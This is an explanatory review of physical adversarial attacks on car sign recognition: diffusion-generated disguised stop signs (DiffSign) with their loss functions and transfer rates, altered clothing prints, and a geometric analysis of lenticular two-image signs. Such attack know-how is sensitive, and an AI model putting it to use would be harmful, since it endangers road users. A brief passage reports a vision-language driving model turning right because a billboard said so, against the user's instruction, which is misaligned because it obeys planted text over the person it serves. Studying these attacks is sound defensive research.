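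*Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) reports a 95.2% success rate for a custom sign, but this is not a replication of the earlier road result. The figure matches the 95.24% in *Rogue Signs*, several researchers worked on both papers, and the 2019 paper refers readers to the earlier workshop paper for the details.

In the new part of their work, Sehwag and colleagues extended the digital attack to other kinds of image. They altered unfamiliar pictures until classifiers trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle gave the pictures a chosen label. They also tested ODIN, a method for rejecting unfamiliar images. ODIN slightly adjusts each image and divides the logits by a large constant, which makes the confidences of familiar and unfamiliar images easier to separate. It then rejects those whose confidence falls below a threshold.

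ODIN detected more than 78% of the unaltered unfamiliar images in each set. When the team changed each colour value in general photographs by up to about 6% of its range, ODIN missed 97.4% of them. Another method, which trains the classifier to spread its confidence evenly across the classes when given an unfamiliar image, missed up to 47.5% of the altered images. None of these classifiers read traffic signs, and the team did not print the images. Still, the results suggest that the logo attack exploited a general weakness of confidence-based filters rather than a flaw specific to one sign classifier.

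The work of Morgulis and colleagues is the most direct successor to the printing method. Pavlitska and colleagues name it as the extension of *DARTS* in their 2023 survey, and none of the other attacks in the survey's overview starts from a logo or a blank sign. Morgulis's team changed the simulation of light to scale the image's brightness, because adding the same number to every colour value models outdoor conditions poorly. The team also drew new random transformations at every step, whereas *DARTS*, by the team's account, fixed the set in advance. Drawing 32 new transformations at each of 3,000 steps gives 96,000 different views and takes less computation per step than using 128 fixed ones.

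Morgulis and colleagues then tested printed signs on a production car. They expected fewer than 5% of their signs to transfer, so they screened about 1,500 candidates against a second classifier and printed only some of the best. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs did so on almost every lap. As with the custom signs in *DARTS*, this rate applies to a preselected group. The team also counted a sign as successful if it made the recognition system freeze for about a minute.

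However, these were altered speed limit signs, which the car's software could be expected to detect as signs, so the attack only had to change the number. The experiment shows that this kind of optimisation can transfer to a production system, but it does not show whether the system would detect a logo as a sign.

*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reports that YOLO and Faster R-CNN still recognised stop signs that Eykholt's team had altered to fool a classifier. The paper argues that one reason is that a detector has to find its own box around the sign and places it imprecisely, so an adversarial pattern must keep working as the box shifts. *DARTS* simulates changes of view but does not optimise against a detector's search for the sign.

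Attacks designed for detectors could overcome this obstacle. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) introduced stickers that made a detector report stop signs that did not exist, although the physical tests took place in a stationary laboratory setup, according to Pavlitska's survey. *Seeing isn't Believing* then addressed changes in distance by combining a long-range pattern and a short-range pattern in one object. Its hiding and appearing attacks worked on YOLO and Faster R-CNN at distances from 1 to 25 metres, with success rates of up to 92.4%.

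An appearing attack on a trained detector is therefore possible, but the evidence comes from patterns optimised for that purpose, not from the logos in *DARTS*. *DARTS* leaves attacks on such detectors to future work. Attacks that optimise individual pixels transfer poorly between detectors, and Ma and colleagues point out that the resulting patterns also often contain conspicuous noise.

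## Generated pictures that look like adverts or graffiti and are detected as signs

Attacks that optimise individual pixels produce noisy-looking images because the optimiser chooses whatever colours raise the model's score. Nothing in the search favours the outlines, surfaces and shading of ordinary pictures.

The same freedom helps explain why these attacks transfer poorly to other models. *NatADiff* (2025), which studies attacks on general image classifiers, argues that pixel-based methods rely on small pockets of adversarial images close to ordinary ones. If these pockets are in different places for each model, an image tuned to fool one model will usually fail to fool another. In the study's tests, two standard pixel-based attacks transferred worst. Diffusion-generated pictures fooled the attacked model about as often as those two attacks did, and fooled other models much more often.

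A text-to-image diffusion model generates a picture from a written prompt. During training, the model learns to remove noise added to pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by the prompt. An attacker who uses such a model searches among the pictures it can generate, most of which look like photographs or artwork.

*Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) introduced an early method of this kind and found that the prompt keeps the patch looking natural. Without the prompt, the patch stopped looking natural before it reached the attack's usual strength. In *Diff-NAT*, Wu, Zhang and Ma re-examined patches that hide people from surveillance cameras and found that requiring a natural appearance narrows the search and weakens the attack.

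### Prompts that remove what people look for

Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023) showed in *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models* that generated pictures can fool detectors without any optimisation. In what they call the natural denoising diffusion attack, the prompt names a stop sign but changes one or more of the features people use to recognise it (shape, colour, lettering and surface pattern). For example, it might ask for a blue stop sign or one with "hello" on it.

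The team used each of three diffusion models to generate 50 pictures for every combination of changed features. It then ran five detectors on the pictures, all trained on COCO, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. When the prompt changed only the lettering, the detectors reported a stop sign in an average of 88% of the pictures from DeepFloyd IF, the generator that worked best. When the prompt changed all four features, the figure was 32% for DeepFloyd IF, 28% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 6% for DALL-E 2.

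The first result is not very surprising, because a red octagon with the wrong word on it still looks much like a stop sign, and "stop sign" is the only road sign among COCO's labels. In the team's survey, 7% of people saw a stop sign in such pictures, but only 65% saw one in photographs of real stop signs. The 32% rate is stronger evidence that detectors respond to something people overlook, though it varied widely between detectors. YOLOv3 reported a stop sign in 60% of those DeepFloyd pictures and YOLOv5 in none.

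The team also showed 11 printed pictures to the windscreen cameras of a Tesla Model 3, and the car displayed a stop sign for 8 of them. Some of the successful pictures were blue, purple or green, which makes a chance resemblance unlikely. However, the team had picked the 11 pictures for their high detector scores, and the pictures worked less reliably at other distances. The team concluded that the attack might not be an immediate threat to a fast-moving car.

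### Why the pictures work, and why many stop working in a street

Sato and colleagues suggest that diffusion models reproduce non-robust features, patterns that help a network predict a label but mean nothing to people. To test this, they trained one classifier on ordinary photographs and a second on photographs processed to remove such features. Both labelled 93% of the normal generated stop signs as stop signs. When the prompts changed all four features of the sign, the first classifier labelled 78% as stop signs and the second 61%.

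This fits the explanation, but most of the difference came from DALL-E 2, whose pictures had fooled the detectors least. With DeepFloyd IF, the two classifiers scored 98% and 92%, so removing non-robust features barely weakened the most effective pictures. The team acknowledges that its experiments do not establish the cause.

The paper also tested whether the attack works because generators and classifiers learn from the same images. On three datasets of small images, the attack worked almost equally well whether the two had trained on the same half of the data or on different halves.

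The high detection rates came from generated pictures viewed on their own, whereas a car's camera captures a small object in a busy street. In *MAGIC*, Xing, Chung and colleagues (2024) pasted the attack's published pictures into street photographs and onto plain black images at the same size and position. YOLOv5 generally reported fewer stop signs in the street scenes. It detected one picture with a confidence of 0.80 in one street and missed it in another. Position also affected detection much more for small pictures than for large ones.

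Xing and colleagues responded with a system of three language-model agents. One writes the prompt, another chooses where to place the picture in a given scene, and the third tests the result on a detector and triggers another attempt if the picture fails. This attack is less simple than the original because each picture now suits a particular street.

Ma and colleagues found an even larger drop. They shrank the generated pictures to between 60 and 150 pixels across, rotated them by up to 15 degrees and pasted them into 1,000 varied backgrounds. Eight detectors reported a stop sign in an average of 15.3% of the scenes. The rate rose to 45.8% when the pictures contained the word STOP, which a driver could also read.

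### How DiffSign steers a generated picture

In November 2025, Ma and colleagues introduced DiffSign, which adds feedback from a detector to the generation process. The diffusion model generates a picture from a prompt such as a stop sign with a ghost painted on it. The software transforms the picture, pastes it into a photograph of a real scene and runs YOLO v5 on the result. It then adjusts the starting noise, along with a numerical input that normally stands for an empty prompt, to improve the next picture's result. Because the optimiser changes these inputs and not the finished pixels, each picture is still one that the diffusion model can generate.

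The search minimises

$$L = L_s + \lambda L_d$$

The detection loss, L_d, measures how far the picture is from being detected as the target sign. The similarity loss, L_s, measures how far it is from the disguise the attacker wants, and λ sets the balance between them. The detection loss is

$$L_d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\max(0,\; s^{*}-s_i)\big)^2$$

Here sᵢ is the detector's score for the target sign in one of N candidate boxes, and s* is the score at which the system reports a sign. If s* is 0.5, a box that scores 0.3 adds 0.2², or 0.04, to the loss, and a box that scores 0.7 adds nothing. The loss used for the 2018 logos rewarded a large lead over other labels, whereas this one doesn't reward raising a score above s*.

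**Cropping** is needed because diffusion models tend to draw whole scenes. Without it, the optimiser could lower the loss by adding signs to the background, which wouldn't help an attacker who wants to print one object. DiffSign checks whether the detector already finds the target sign in the picture. If it does, DiffSign cuts out that object and continues with it alone. Otherwise, it uses the whole picture. The team illustrates the problem but gives no success rate for DiffSign without cropping.

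A related filter computes the detection loss only on the candidate boxes that overlap most with the pasted object. Without it, the optimisation would also target boxes elsewhere in the scene or on fragments of the object.

DiffSign uses **masked prompts** to keep the disguise from turning back into a stop sign. The full prompt has to mention the sign so that the generated picture keeps features the detector responds to. For the similarity loss, DiffSign removes the mention of the sign and keeps only the description of the disguise, such as "with a ghost on it".

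The **CLIP-based loss** then compares this shortened prompt with the picture. CLIP is a model that converts pictures and text into vectors (lists of numbers) that point in similar directions when a picture fits a description. The loss is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it falls as the picture looks more like the described disguise.

**Style guidance** helps when the diffusion model draws the target sign badly. Image guidance starts the search from noise from which the model would reproduce a reference picture, so the result keeps some of that picture's appearance. Text guidance starts from noise that would give a real sign, and the attacker changes part of the description, for example by replacing the number with a robot.

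### What each component contributes

The team removed or changed components and repeated the digital test on YOLO v5. The table gives the share of scenes in which the detector reported the target sign.

| Version of DiffSign | Stop sign | Chinese speed limit sign |
|---|---|---|
| Without the detection loss | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Without the box filter | 19.2% | 22.4% |
| Without the similarity loss | 88.6% | 81.7% |
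| Without style guidance | 82.2% | 14.6% |
| With style guidance by image | 66.9% | 65.7% |
| With style guidance by text | 85.8% | 82.5% |

Feedback from the detector accounts for nearly all of the success. But the 0.9% slightly understates what a diffusion model achieves without that feedback, because the similarity loss was making the picture look more like a ghost and less like a stop sign. Pictures from the earlier diffusion attack, which had no such loss, fooled the same detector in 8.3% of scenes.

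The similarity loss helps disguise the pictures but does not make the attack more effective. Without it, success rates stayed high, but the pictures often contained the word STOP, and people could recognise them.

Ma and colleagues attribute the gap between 82.2% and 14.6% to Stable Diffusion's training data, from which the model learned to represent stop signs well but not Chinese speed limit signs. In one unguided attempt to disguise a speed limit sign as a robot, the detector detected only the robot's leg joints as speed limit signs.

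Text guidance raised the success rate for speed limits to 82.5%, but it starts from a picture of a real speed limit sign, so the result may keep much of the sign's layout. The 65.7% for image guidance better indicates how often an attack succeeds when it starts from an unrelated design. For stop signs, imitating a chosen image lowered the success rate by about 15 percentage points, the kind of trade-off Wu and colleagues describe.

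### Distance, angle and light outdoors

For the outdoor tests, the team printed the pictures as posters 60 cm square and filmed them from different angles while approaching from 30 metres. The camera had the same focal length and resolution as the cameras in Baidu's Apollo driving system.

| Light | Stop sign | 5 km/h speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny, about 18,000 lux | 85.4% | 97.7% |
| Cloudy, about 7,000 lux | 74.7% | 98.8% |
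| Night, about 80 lux | 47.8% | 96.6% |

The overall average of 83.3% combines two very different results. The false speed limit worked in nearly every frame in all three conditions, while the false stop sign averaged about 69% and did much worse at night, especially from far away. The team does not explain why the speed limit did better. One likely reason is that its disguise preserved more of the real sign.

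These rates come from YOLO v5, the detector that DiffSign used as feedback. They are therefore white-box results, although the printing, camera and daylight were real.

### Transfer to seven other detectors

DiffSign's main advantage over pixel-based attacks is that it works better against models other than the one used to create the attack. The next table gives results from the comparison in 1,000 digital scenes and covers only stop signs.

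| Attack | Detector used to build or select it | Seven other detectors | Average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffSign | 82.2% | 42.0% to 100% | 82.7% |
| Sato and colleagues, without the word STOP | 8.3% | 1.6% to 44.4% | 15.3% |
| Sato and colleagues, with the word STOP | 39.9% | 28.1% to 78.2% | 45.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues, optimised pixels | 98.6% | 0.5% to 20.4% | 17.0% |

DiffSign worked as well on seven other detectors as on the one used to develop it. In digital tests, its lowest success rate was 42.0%, against DETR, a transformer-based detector. Outdoors, on a sunny day with the camera facing the poster, DETR detected the poster as a stop sign in 99% of frames. The outdoor test covered only one, favourable setting, so the digital figure better indicates how DETR responds across varied backgrounds.

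In outdoor tests on six of the other detectors, the printed stop sign had success rates of 64% to 100%. The rate was lowest on YOLO v4, which detected it in every frame within 10 metres but in only 17% of frames between 25 and 30 metres. The false speed limit reached 84% on Faster R-CNN, with its lowest rate, 53%, at less than 5 metres.

The comparison probably favours DiffSign somewhat. Ma and colleagues ran the earlier diffusion attack with prompts chosen for DiffSign, and for the pixel-based attack they used example pictures supplied by Zhao's team. The stop sign detectors were also all trained on COCO, and a car maker's system may not be. Still, the choice of prompts can't easily explain a gap of more than 60 percentage points, and the posters later fooled two production cars. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why the pictures transfer so well.

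The method is also faster than two pixel-based attacks, taking 27 minutes per picture on one data-centre graphics processor, compared with 47 and 63 minutes. According to the team, this is because generated pictures already tolerate changes of view, so they need fewer rounds of expectation over transformation.

### Detection must come early enough to stop the car

To test whether a false detection would affect driving, the team used PASS, a platform that connects driving software to the CARLA simulator. The team ran each attack 10 times from random starting positions. The simulated car stopped for the DiffSign picture in all 10 runs and never stopped for the pictures from the other attacks, including generated ones containing the word STOP.

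The team attributes this mainly to range. The simulated car detected the weaker attacks too late in its approach for them to change what it did. In a separate outdoor comparison, YOLO v3 recognised the DiffSign poster from as far as 30 metres but the pixel-based one only from about 15 metres, even though Zhao's team had optimised the pixel-based attack against YOLO v3.

A car that uses spatial memorization may display a false sign after detecting it only briefly, but it will stop for a false stop sign only if it detects the sign in time. All the simulated runs used one scene, so the contrast between 100% and 0% is more reliable evidence of the effect of range than of how often cars would stop on real roads.

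### From roadside posters to vehicles and clothing

DiffSign fills the main gap in the evidence from the 2018 logos, because all the detectors it tested had learned to treat most of a scene as background. Its pictures also don't have to be round. However, the attacker has less control over the picture, because a diffusion model generates it instead of slightly altering an existing logo.

Ma and colleagues propose putting their pictures on billboards, the backs of vehicles and clothing. They tested posters, which are closest to billboards. A picture on a vehicle ahead could stay in the camera's view much longer than a roadside object, but they did not test a picture on a vehicle.

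In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) altered a picture of a red camellia so that YOLOv5 would detect it as a stop sign, then put it on pedestrians' T-shirts in the CARLA simulator. The target was a driving program that uses a language model to interpret camera images. They found that size is a problem when the picture is worn on clothing. Their method optimised pixels and penalised differences from the original flower picture, so it resembles the 2018 logo attack more than DiffSign.

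The altered flower stopped the car when it replaced the face of a stop sign, or when the team enlarged the pedestrian wearing it until the flower was as big as a stop sign. On a T-shirt of normal size, it did not stop the car in any of 10 runs. When the team spread the flower across two pedestrians who moved along with the car, the car stopped in 5 of 10 runs, but it also stopped in 3 of 10 with the unaltered flower and 1 of 10 with plain T-shirts.

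With so few runs, these differences could easily be due to chance. The driving program also sometimes detected stop signs at this junction when nobody was there. The experiment provides stronger evidence that small, briefly visible pictures have little effect than that the alteration worked. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues note that an ordinary flower print might stop a car by accident.

Graffiti can also have the opposite use, which is to stop a real sign from being recognised. Waseda University's 2026 announcement *A paper got accepted!* describes work by Zhuge, Tsuruoka and colleagues, who used a generative model trained on graffiti to make patches that blend into urban scenes. The patches disrupted sign recognition with a success rate of up to 72.8% and lowered the detector's confidence by an average of 65.8%. The 72.8% figure is a maximum across digital, simulated and physical tests,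 so it isn't comparable with DiffSign's outdoor average.

An attacker may not need a disguised picture to mislead a driving system that uses a vision-language model, which interprets pictures and text together. In a test from *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a user told such a model to drive ahead, but it selected a right turn because a roadside billboard read "TURN RIGHT". A human driver would see the same words but know that an advert is not a traffic instruction.

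## Lenticular prints: how one sign shows two pictures, and whether driver and camera are far enough apart to see different ones

Unlike the attacks described so far, which rely on a model making a mistake, the lenticular attack relies on the driver and the camera viewing the sign from sufficiently different angles. The optics work well at close range, but in an ordinary car the camera is so close to the driver's eyes that both view the sign from almost the same angle until the car has nearly reached it.

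### How one print holds two pictures

A lenticular print shows a different picture when tilted, as on some postcards and badges. Its front is a clear plastic sheet with a row of long, narrow lenses. Behind the lenses, strips from two pictures alternate, each half as wide as a lens, so every lens covers one strip from each picture.

Each lens magnifies only part of what lies behind it, and the viewing angle determines which part. From one direction, the lenses all show strips of the first picture, which together form a complete image, and from another they show strips of the second. The picture changes as the viewer moves up or down if the lenses run across the sign, and as the viewer moves sideways if they run from top to bottom.

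Each picture loses some detail, but a traffic sign has more than enough. With lenses half a millimetre wide, a sign 76 cm tall has about 1,500 rows of them. The classifier the team attacked used images 32 rows high, so each pixel would span nearly 50 lenses.

The two pictures fit within a limited range of angles, called the full viewing range, or O. Inside this range, a viewer looks through each lens at one of the two strips directly behind it, so each picture is visible across half of O. Outside it, the viewer looks through each lens at the strips behind its neighbour, and the two pictures repeat.

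### What determines the viewing range

Sitawarin and colleagues give the full viewing range as

$$O = 2\left[\sin^{-1}\!\left(\frac{p}{2r}\right) - \sin^{-1}\!\left(\frac{n}{n_a}\,\sin\!\left(\sin^{-1}\!\left(\frac{p}{2r}\right) - \tan^{-1}\!\left(\frac{p}{h}\right)\right)\right)\right]$$

Here p is the pitch, or the width of one lens, and r is the radius of its curved surface. h is the distance from the printed back of the sheet to the edge of that surface, so it depends on the sheet's thickness. The refractive index, which measures how strongly a material bends light, is n for the plastic and n_a for air.

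The formula describes the most slanted ray that can travel from a pair of strips through the lens above them. This ray runs from one edge of the pair to the opposite edge of the lens. The table traces it for a hypothetical lens with p = 0.50 mm, r = 0.30 mm, h = 0.67 mm and n = 1.56.

| Step | Expression | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt of the lens surface at its edge | sin⁻¹(p/2r) | 56.4° |
| Slant of the ray inside the plastic | tan⁻¹(p/h) | 36.7° |
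| Angle between the ray and a line perpendicular to the lens surface | 56.4° − 36.7° | 19.7° |
| The same angle once the ray is in the air | sin⁻¹((n/n_a) × sin 19.7°) | 31.6° |
| Slant of the ray outside the sheet | 56.4° − 31.6° | 24.8° |
| Full viewing range O | 2 × 24.8° | 49.6° |

The last step doubles the angle because an equally slanted ray leaves on the other side. The team uses 1.003 for the refractive index of air, although the accepted value is about 1.0003. The difference changes the range in this example by only 0.2 degrees.

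Small changes to the sheet have a larger effect. Increasing h from 0.67 to 0.71 mm reduces the range from 49.6 to 44.1 degrees. A narrower lens on the same sheet also reduces the range, because the strips behind it span a smaller angle. The curvature of the lens and the refractive index of the plastic determine how far the ray bends as it leaves the sheet.

### The 12.5-degree condition

According to Sitawarin and colleagues, an attack succeeds if the viewing angles of the driver and the camera differ by between a quarter and a half of the lens's full viewing range throughout the drive. Their own lens had a full range of 49 to 50 degrees, so the difference has to stay between 12.5 and 25 degrees.

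This condition is a rule of thumb. Each picture is visible across 25 degrees, so two viewers exactly 25 degrees apart always see different pictures. Viewers 12.5 degrees apart may see the same one. If the angle at which the pictures switch is random, they see different pictures half of the time.

By the same reasoning, two viewers less than 12.5 degrees apart can also see different pictures if the changeover falls between them. If they are 0.6 degrees apart, the chance of this is about 2%. The attack is therefore still possible in theory when the angle between driver and camera is small, but the changeover must be very sharp and stay between them for as long as the car is approaching.

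### Three prints on an indoor surface

Sitawarin and colleagues tested three prints, each combining two traffic signs. They stuck the prints to an indoor surface and photographed them with a mobile phone from 1.9 metres away. Holding the phone at heights of 1.5, 0.8 and 0.5 metres gave viewing angles of 8, 25 and 33 degrees. They then ran the photographs through the recognition system they had used for the logos.

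| Print | Label at 8° | Label at 25° | Label at 33° |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Speed limit 60 | No passing | No passing |
| Second | Turn left | Speed limit 60 | Speed limit 60 |
| Third | Turn right | Turn left | Turn left |

In all nine cases, the system correctly labelled the picture visible from that angle, with a confidence of 1.0. The results agree with the condition, since the visible picture changed between viewing angles 17 or 25 degrees apart and stayed the same between angles 8 degrees apart.

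The agreement only weakly supports the 12.5-degree limit, though, because the changeover happened somewhere between 8 and 25 degrees and the team reports no photographs from the angles in between. Such photographs would also have shown whether the two pictures mix near the changeover and how the classifier labels the mixture.

Distance is a more serious limitation. At 1.9 metres, moving the phone by 0.7 metres changed the viewing angle by 17 degrees. At 25 metres, where the team's road tests began, the same three viewing angles would put the phone 3.5, 11.7 and 16.2 metres below the sign, all of which are underground for a roadside sign of normal height.

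The team's road tests used flat posters, not lenticular signs, so the reported success rates above 90% do not apply to this attack. The team suggests making a print that combines a logo with a traffic sign, but does not report how the system classified one. The phone stood in for both the camera and the driver, so the test provides no evidence of what a person would notice.

### The classifier makes no error

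Because the classifier correctly names the sign in front of the camera, a more accurate classifier would only read the attacker's picture more reliably.

Defences that make a model harder to fool do not help against lenticular prints. One such defence is adversarial training, in which developers add altered images and their correct labels to the training data. Sitawarin and colleagues call it completely ineffective against these prints, because there is no alteration for the model to learn to resist. A system would need other evidence that something is wrong, such as readings that differ between views.

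Transfer between models is not a problem for the attacker either, so the attack's weak point is the assumption that the driver sees a different picture from the camera.

### Where the driver's eyes and the camera are

The cameras that read signs are usually near the top centre of the windscreen. Vehicle Service Pros' *As ADAS evolves, forward-facing cameras play a growing role* gives the normal position of a forward-facing camera as in or near the rear-view mirror, and Mazda's *Camera and Sensors* gives the same location for the camera used in its sign recognition. The camera is therefore slightly above the driver's eyes and slightly to one side.

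The calculations below assume that the driver's eyes are 1.2 metres above the road and the camera is 0.25 metres higher. These values are plausible for an ordinary car but were not measured. *A Survey of Vehicle Forward Lighting System Mounting Height* (2025) warns that eye-height estimates from one or two decades ago are unlikely to fit today's larger American vehicles. But taller vehicles have both higher seats and higher windscreens, so the gap between eyes and camera should change less than the height of either.

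If a gap g separates the two viewers and the sign is a distance x ahead, their viewing angles differ by about

$$\Delta\theta \approx \tan^{-1}\!\left(\frac{g}{x}\right)$$

If the camera is 0.25 metres from the driver's eyes, their viewing angles differ by 0.6 degrees when the sign is 25 metres away, about a twentieth of the required 12.5 degrees. The difference reaches 12.5 degrees only when the sign is 1.1 metres ahead. To differ by 12.5 degrees at 25 metres, the camera would have to be 5.5 metres from the driver's eyes.

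The table repeats the calculation for other gaps. The sideways, bumper and roof gaps are also assumptions.

| Camera position | Gap | Difference at 50 m | At 25 m | At 10 m | At 5 m | Distance at which it reaches 12.5° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windscreen, above the eyes | 0.25 m | 0.3° | 0.6° | 1.4° | 2.9° | 1.1 m |
| Windscreen, to one side of the eyes | 0.40 m | 0.5° | 0.9° | 2.3° | 4.6° | 1.8 m |
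| Bumper, below the eyes | 0.70 m | 0.8° | 1.6° | 4.0° | 8.0° | 3.2 m |
| Roof, above the eyes | 1.00 m | 1.1° | 2.3° | 5.7° | 11.3° | 4.5 m |

The exact gap does not change the result much. If the camera were 0.5 metres above the driver's eyes, twice the assumed distance, their viewing angles at 25 metres would still differ by only 1.1 degrees.

A car at 50 km/h covers the last 1.1 metres in 0.08 seconds. The team's system processed six frames a second, so it would usually process none in that time. The driver and the camera have also seen the same picture throughout the approach before that point. If the picture shows a false speed limit, the driver has had as long to notice it as the system has had to read it.

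### How sign heights reduce the difference further

The formula assumes that the driver and the camera look at the sign almost straight on, but real signs are mounted higher. The Federal Highway Administration sets the US national rules in its *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*. The December 2023 edition requires the bottom of a roadside sign to be at least 5 feet (1.5 m) above the road in rural areas and 7 feet (2.1 m) in built-up areas with parked cars, cyclists or pedestrians. Signs over the road normally need 17 feet (5.2 m) of clearance.

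When a sign is above both the driver and the camera, their upward viewing angles get steeper as the car approaches. The difference between these angles grows at first, then shrinks as the car gets very close. The next table gives the maximum difference for a sign 76 cm tall at each minimum height.

| Position of the sign | Height of its centre | Largest difference | Distance at which this occurs |
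|---|---|---|---|
| Rural roadside | 1.9 m | 12.4° | 0.6 m |
| Built-up roadside | 2.5 m | 6.0° | 1.2 m |
| Above the road | 5.6 m | 1.7° | 4.2 m |

With these assumptions, a driver and a windscreen camera never meet the published condition for any of the three signs. They nearly meet it for the rural sign, but only when the sign is 0.6 metres ahead. At that point it is almost directly beside the car and would be outside a forward-facing camera's view.

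### Using the sideways gap

A print can also switch pictures as the viewer moves from side to side, which would use the larger gap between the driver's seat and the middle of the windscreen. But the position of a roadside sign, beside the lane, again keeps the two viewing angles close together.

FHWA guidance puts a roadside sign at least 12 feet (3.7 m) from the edge of the traffic lanes where there is no wide shoulder. For a car in the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide, the centre of the sign is about 5.8 metres to the side of the camera. The difference between the driver's and the camera's horizontal viewing angles peaks at 1.9 degrees, about 6 metres before the sign. In built-up areas with little space, the sign may be as close as 1 foot (0.3 m) to the kerb, and at that distance the peak is about 4 degrees.

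The driver's sideways viewing angle changes much more than this during the approach. For the rural sign, it grows from 14 degrees at 25 metres to 51 degrees at 5 metres. Each picture is visible across only 25 degrees, so the driver must see the sign change at least once.

The camera sees the same change a moment after the driver. If the changeover is at 25 degrees, the picture changes for the driver 13.4 metres before the sign and for the camera 12.5 metres before it. They see different pictures for less than a metre of travel, or 0.06 seconds at 50 km/h.

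Slanting the lenses would not help much either. The driver's eyes and the camera are 0.47 metres apart in a straight line, which is an angle of 1.1 degrees at 25 metres. No lens direction can separate the two viewers by more than that.

### Bumper cameras, roof cameras and pedestrians

Security researcher Harkness had the same idea, described in *Lenticular printing for delivering adversarial examples to autonomous vehicles*, after reading about a child-abuse charity's poster that shows one message at an adult's height and another at a child's. Harkness thought such a sign could work if the car's camera were at bumper height, like a parking camera, but was unsure whether a dashboard camera would be far enough below the driver's eyes.

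The charity's poster works because people stand close to it. If an adult's eyes are 0.4 metres higher than a child's, their viewing angles differ by 11 degrees at 2 metres but by only 0.9 degrees at 25 metres. Even a parking camera in the bumper would meet the published condition only when the sign was about 3 metres ahead, and carmakers do not normally use these cameras to read signs.

A roof camera, as on some driverless taxis, gives the attacker the best chance. If it is a metre above a passenger's eyes, it meets the condition within about 4.5 metres of the sign, but a car needs to read a speed limit or a stop sign much earlier. At 25 metres the two viewing angles differ by 2.3 degrees, so an unusually sharp print might separate the views sooner, but nobody appears to have tried it.

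In a driverless taxi, however, the passengers' view matters less, because none of them is driving. The attacker would mainly need to avoid suspicion from people outside. A pedestrian 2 metres from a sign in a built-up area looks up at it steeply, at an angle that can differ from a distant car's by more than 20 degrees. A lenticular sign could therefore look harmless to someone standing next to it. It would not look harmless to drivers of ordinary cars on the same road, because they would see almost the same picture as their cars' cameras.

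### Why a lens with a narrower range does not help

The condition depends on O, so an attacker might try a lens with a smaller viewing range. *Lenticular Printing*, a supplier's glossary, gives a range of 15 to 30 degrees for narrow-angle lenses. A 15-degree lens reduces the required difference to 3.75 degrees. A windscreen camera 0.25 metres above the driver's eyes reaches that difference 3.8 metres from the sign, which is better for the attacker than 1.1 metres but still far too late.

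To meet the condition at 25 metres, the lens would need a range of about 1.1 to 2.3 degrees. The next table gives the range required at several distances and the driver's vertical viewing angle to the centre of the rural sign.

| Distance to the sign | Difference between driver and camera | Lens range that meets the condition | Driver's viewing angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.3° | 0.6° to 1.1° | 0.8° |
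| 25 m | 0.6° | 1.1° to 2.3° | 1.6° |
| 12.5 m | 1.1° | 2.3° to 4.6° | 3.2° |
| 5 m | 2.9° | 5.7° to 11.5° | 8.0° |

No single lens meets the condition throughout the car's approach to the sign. The condition's upper limit is twice its lower limit, and the difference between the driver's and camera's viewing angles doubles each time the distance halves. A lens that meets the condition at 25 metres therefore stops meeting it by the time the car is 12.5 metres away.

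The driver would also see the sign change. With a range of 2.3 degrees, each picture fills 1.15 degrees, but the driver's viewing angle changes by 1.6 degrees between 25 and 12.5 metres, so the picture must change at least once in that stretch. Between 50 and 5 metres, it would change six or seven times, and this flickering would make the sign conspicuous.

Such a lens would be impractically thick anyway. As a rough estimate, a sheet with lenses 0.5 mm wide would have to be about 20 mm thick to have a range of 2.3 degrees, compared with 0.8 mm for the invented 50-degree sheet in the earlier example.

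### The sign is taller than the gap between eyes and camera

The calculations so far treat the sign as a single point, but a viewer sees its top and bottom from different angles. For a sign 76 cm tall at 25 metres, these angles differ by 1.7 degrees, three times the difference between the driver's and the camera's viewing angles.

This causes a problem even if the changeover between the pictures is perfectly sharp. On a flat print with evenly spaced strips, the changeover appears as a horizontal line across the sign, with one picture above it and the other below. The line moves as the viewer approaches. The camera is 0.25 metres higher than the driver, so at any distance it sees the line exactly 0.25 metres higher on the sign. The two viewers therefore see different pictures on at most a third of the sign.

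A printer can adjust the spacing of the strips so that the whole print changes at once, but only for one viewing distance, and the distance keeps changing as a car approaches the sign. With the very narrow lens described above, an unadjusted sign would not show a complete picture at 25 metres, because each picture would fill a band only half a metre high.

A roof camera largely avoids this objection, because its assumed one-metre gap from the driver is larger than the sign. The attack still depends on a sharp changeover between pictures, and real prints fall short of that. *Wide format lenticular printing*, an article from the printing trade body FESPA, quotes a specialist who says that prints with two alternating pictures usually have about 5% ghosting when lit from the front, meaning the hidden picture remains faintly visible. Daylight and headlights light road signs from the front.

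The effect is stronger near the changeover. *High-resolution light field prints by nanoscale 3D printing* (2020) describes prints with lenses less than a twentieth of a millimetre wide, designed for viewpoints 8 degrees apart. A camera between two of these viewpoints recorded both views fused together, because each lens focused on parts of two neighbouring strips. A driver and a windscreen camera are at least 8 degrees apart only within 1.8 metres of the sign. Other prints could be sharper, but this design gives a sense of how small 0.6 degrees is.

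ISO has a standard for measuring these faults, *Photography — Lenticular print for changing images — Measurements of image quality* (2024), which covers the mixing of pictures, the viewing range, errors in the intended angle and unevenness across the print. Sitawarin's team published its indoor test before this standard existed and, of these measurements, reported only the viewing range of the lens.

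The attack would also be harder at night. FHWA requires regulatory and warning signs to be retroreflective or illuminated, so that they keep the same shape and a similar colour after dark. An ordinary lenticular print is neither, so in headlights it would probably look dull beside real signs.

### Putting the sign at eye height

Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that the driver might see the picture change as the car approaches, but say an attacker can estimate the heights of the driver's eyes and the camera from the vehicle's height. They add that, on a flat road, a sign at the driver's eye height keeps the driver's viewing angle at zero.

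This holds the driver's viewing angle steady but does not move the camera further from the driver. Their viewing angles still differ by 0.6 degrees at 25 metres and by 12.5 degrees at 1.1 metres. The reply therefore addresses the problem of the driver seeing both pictures, but not that of the driver and camera seeing the same one.

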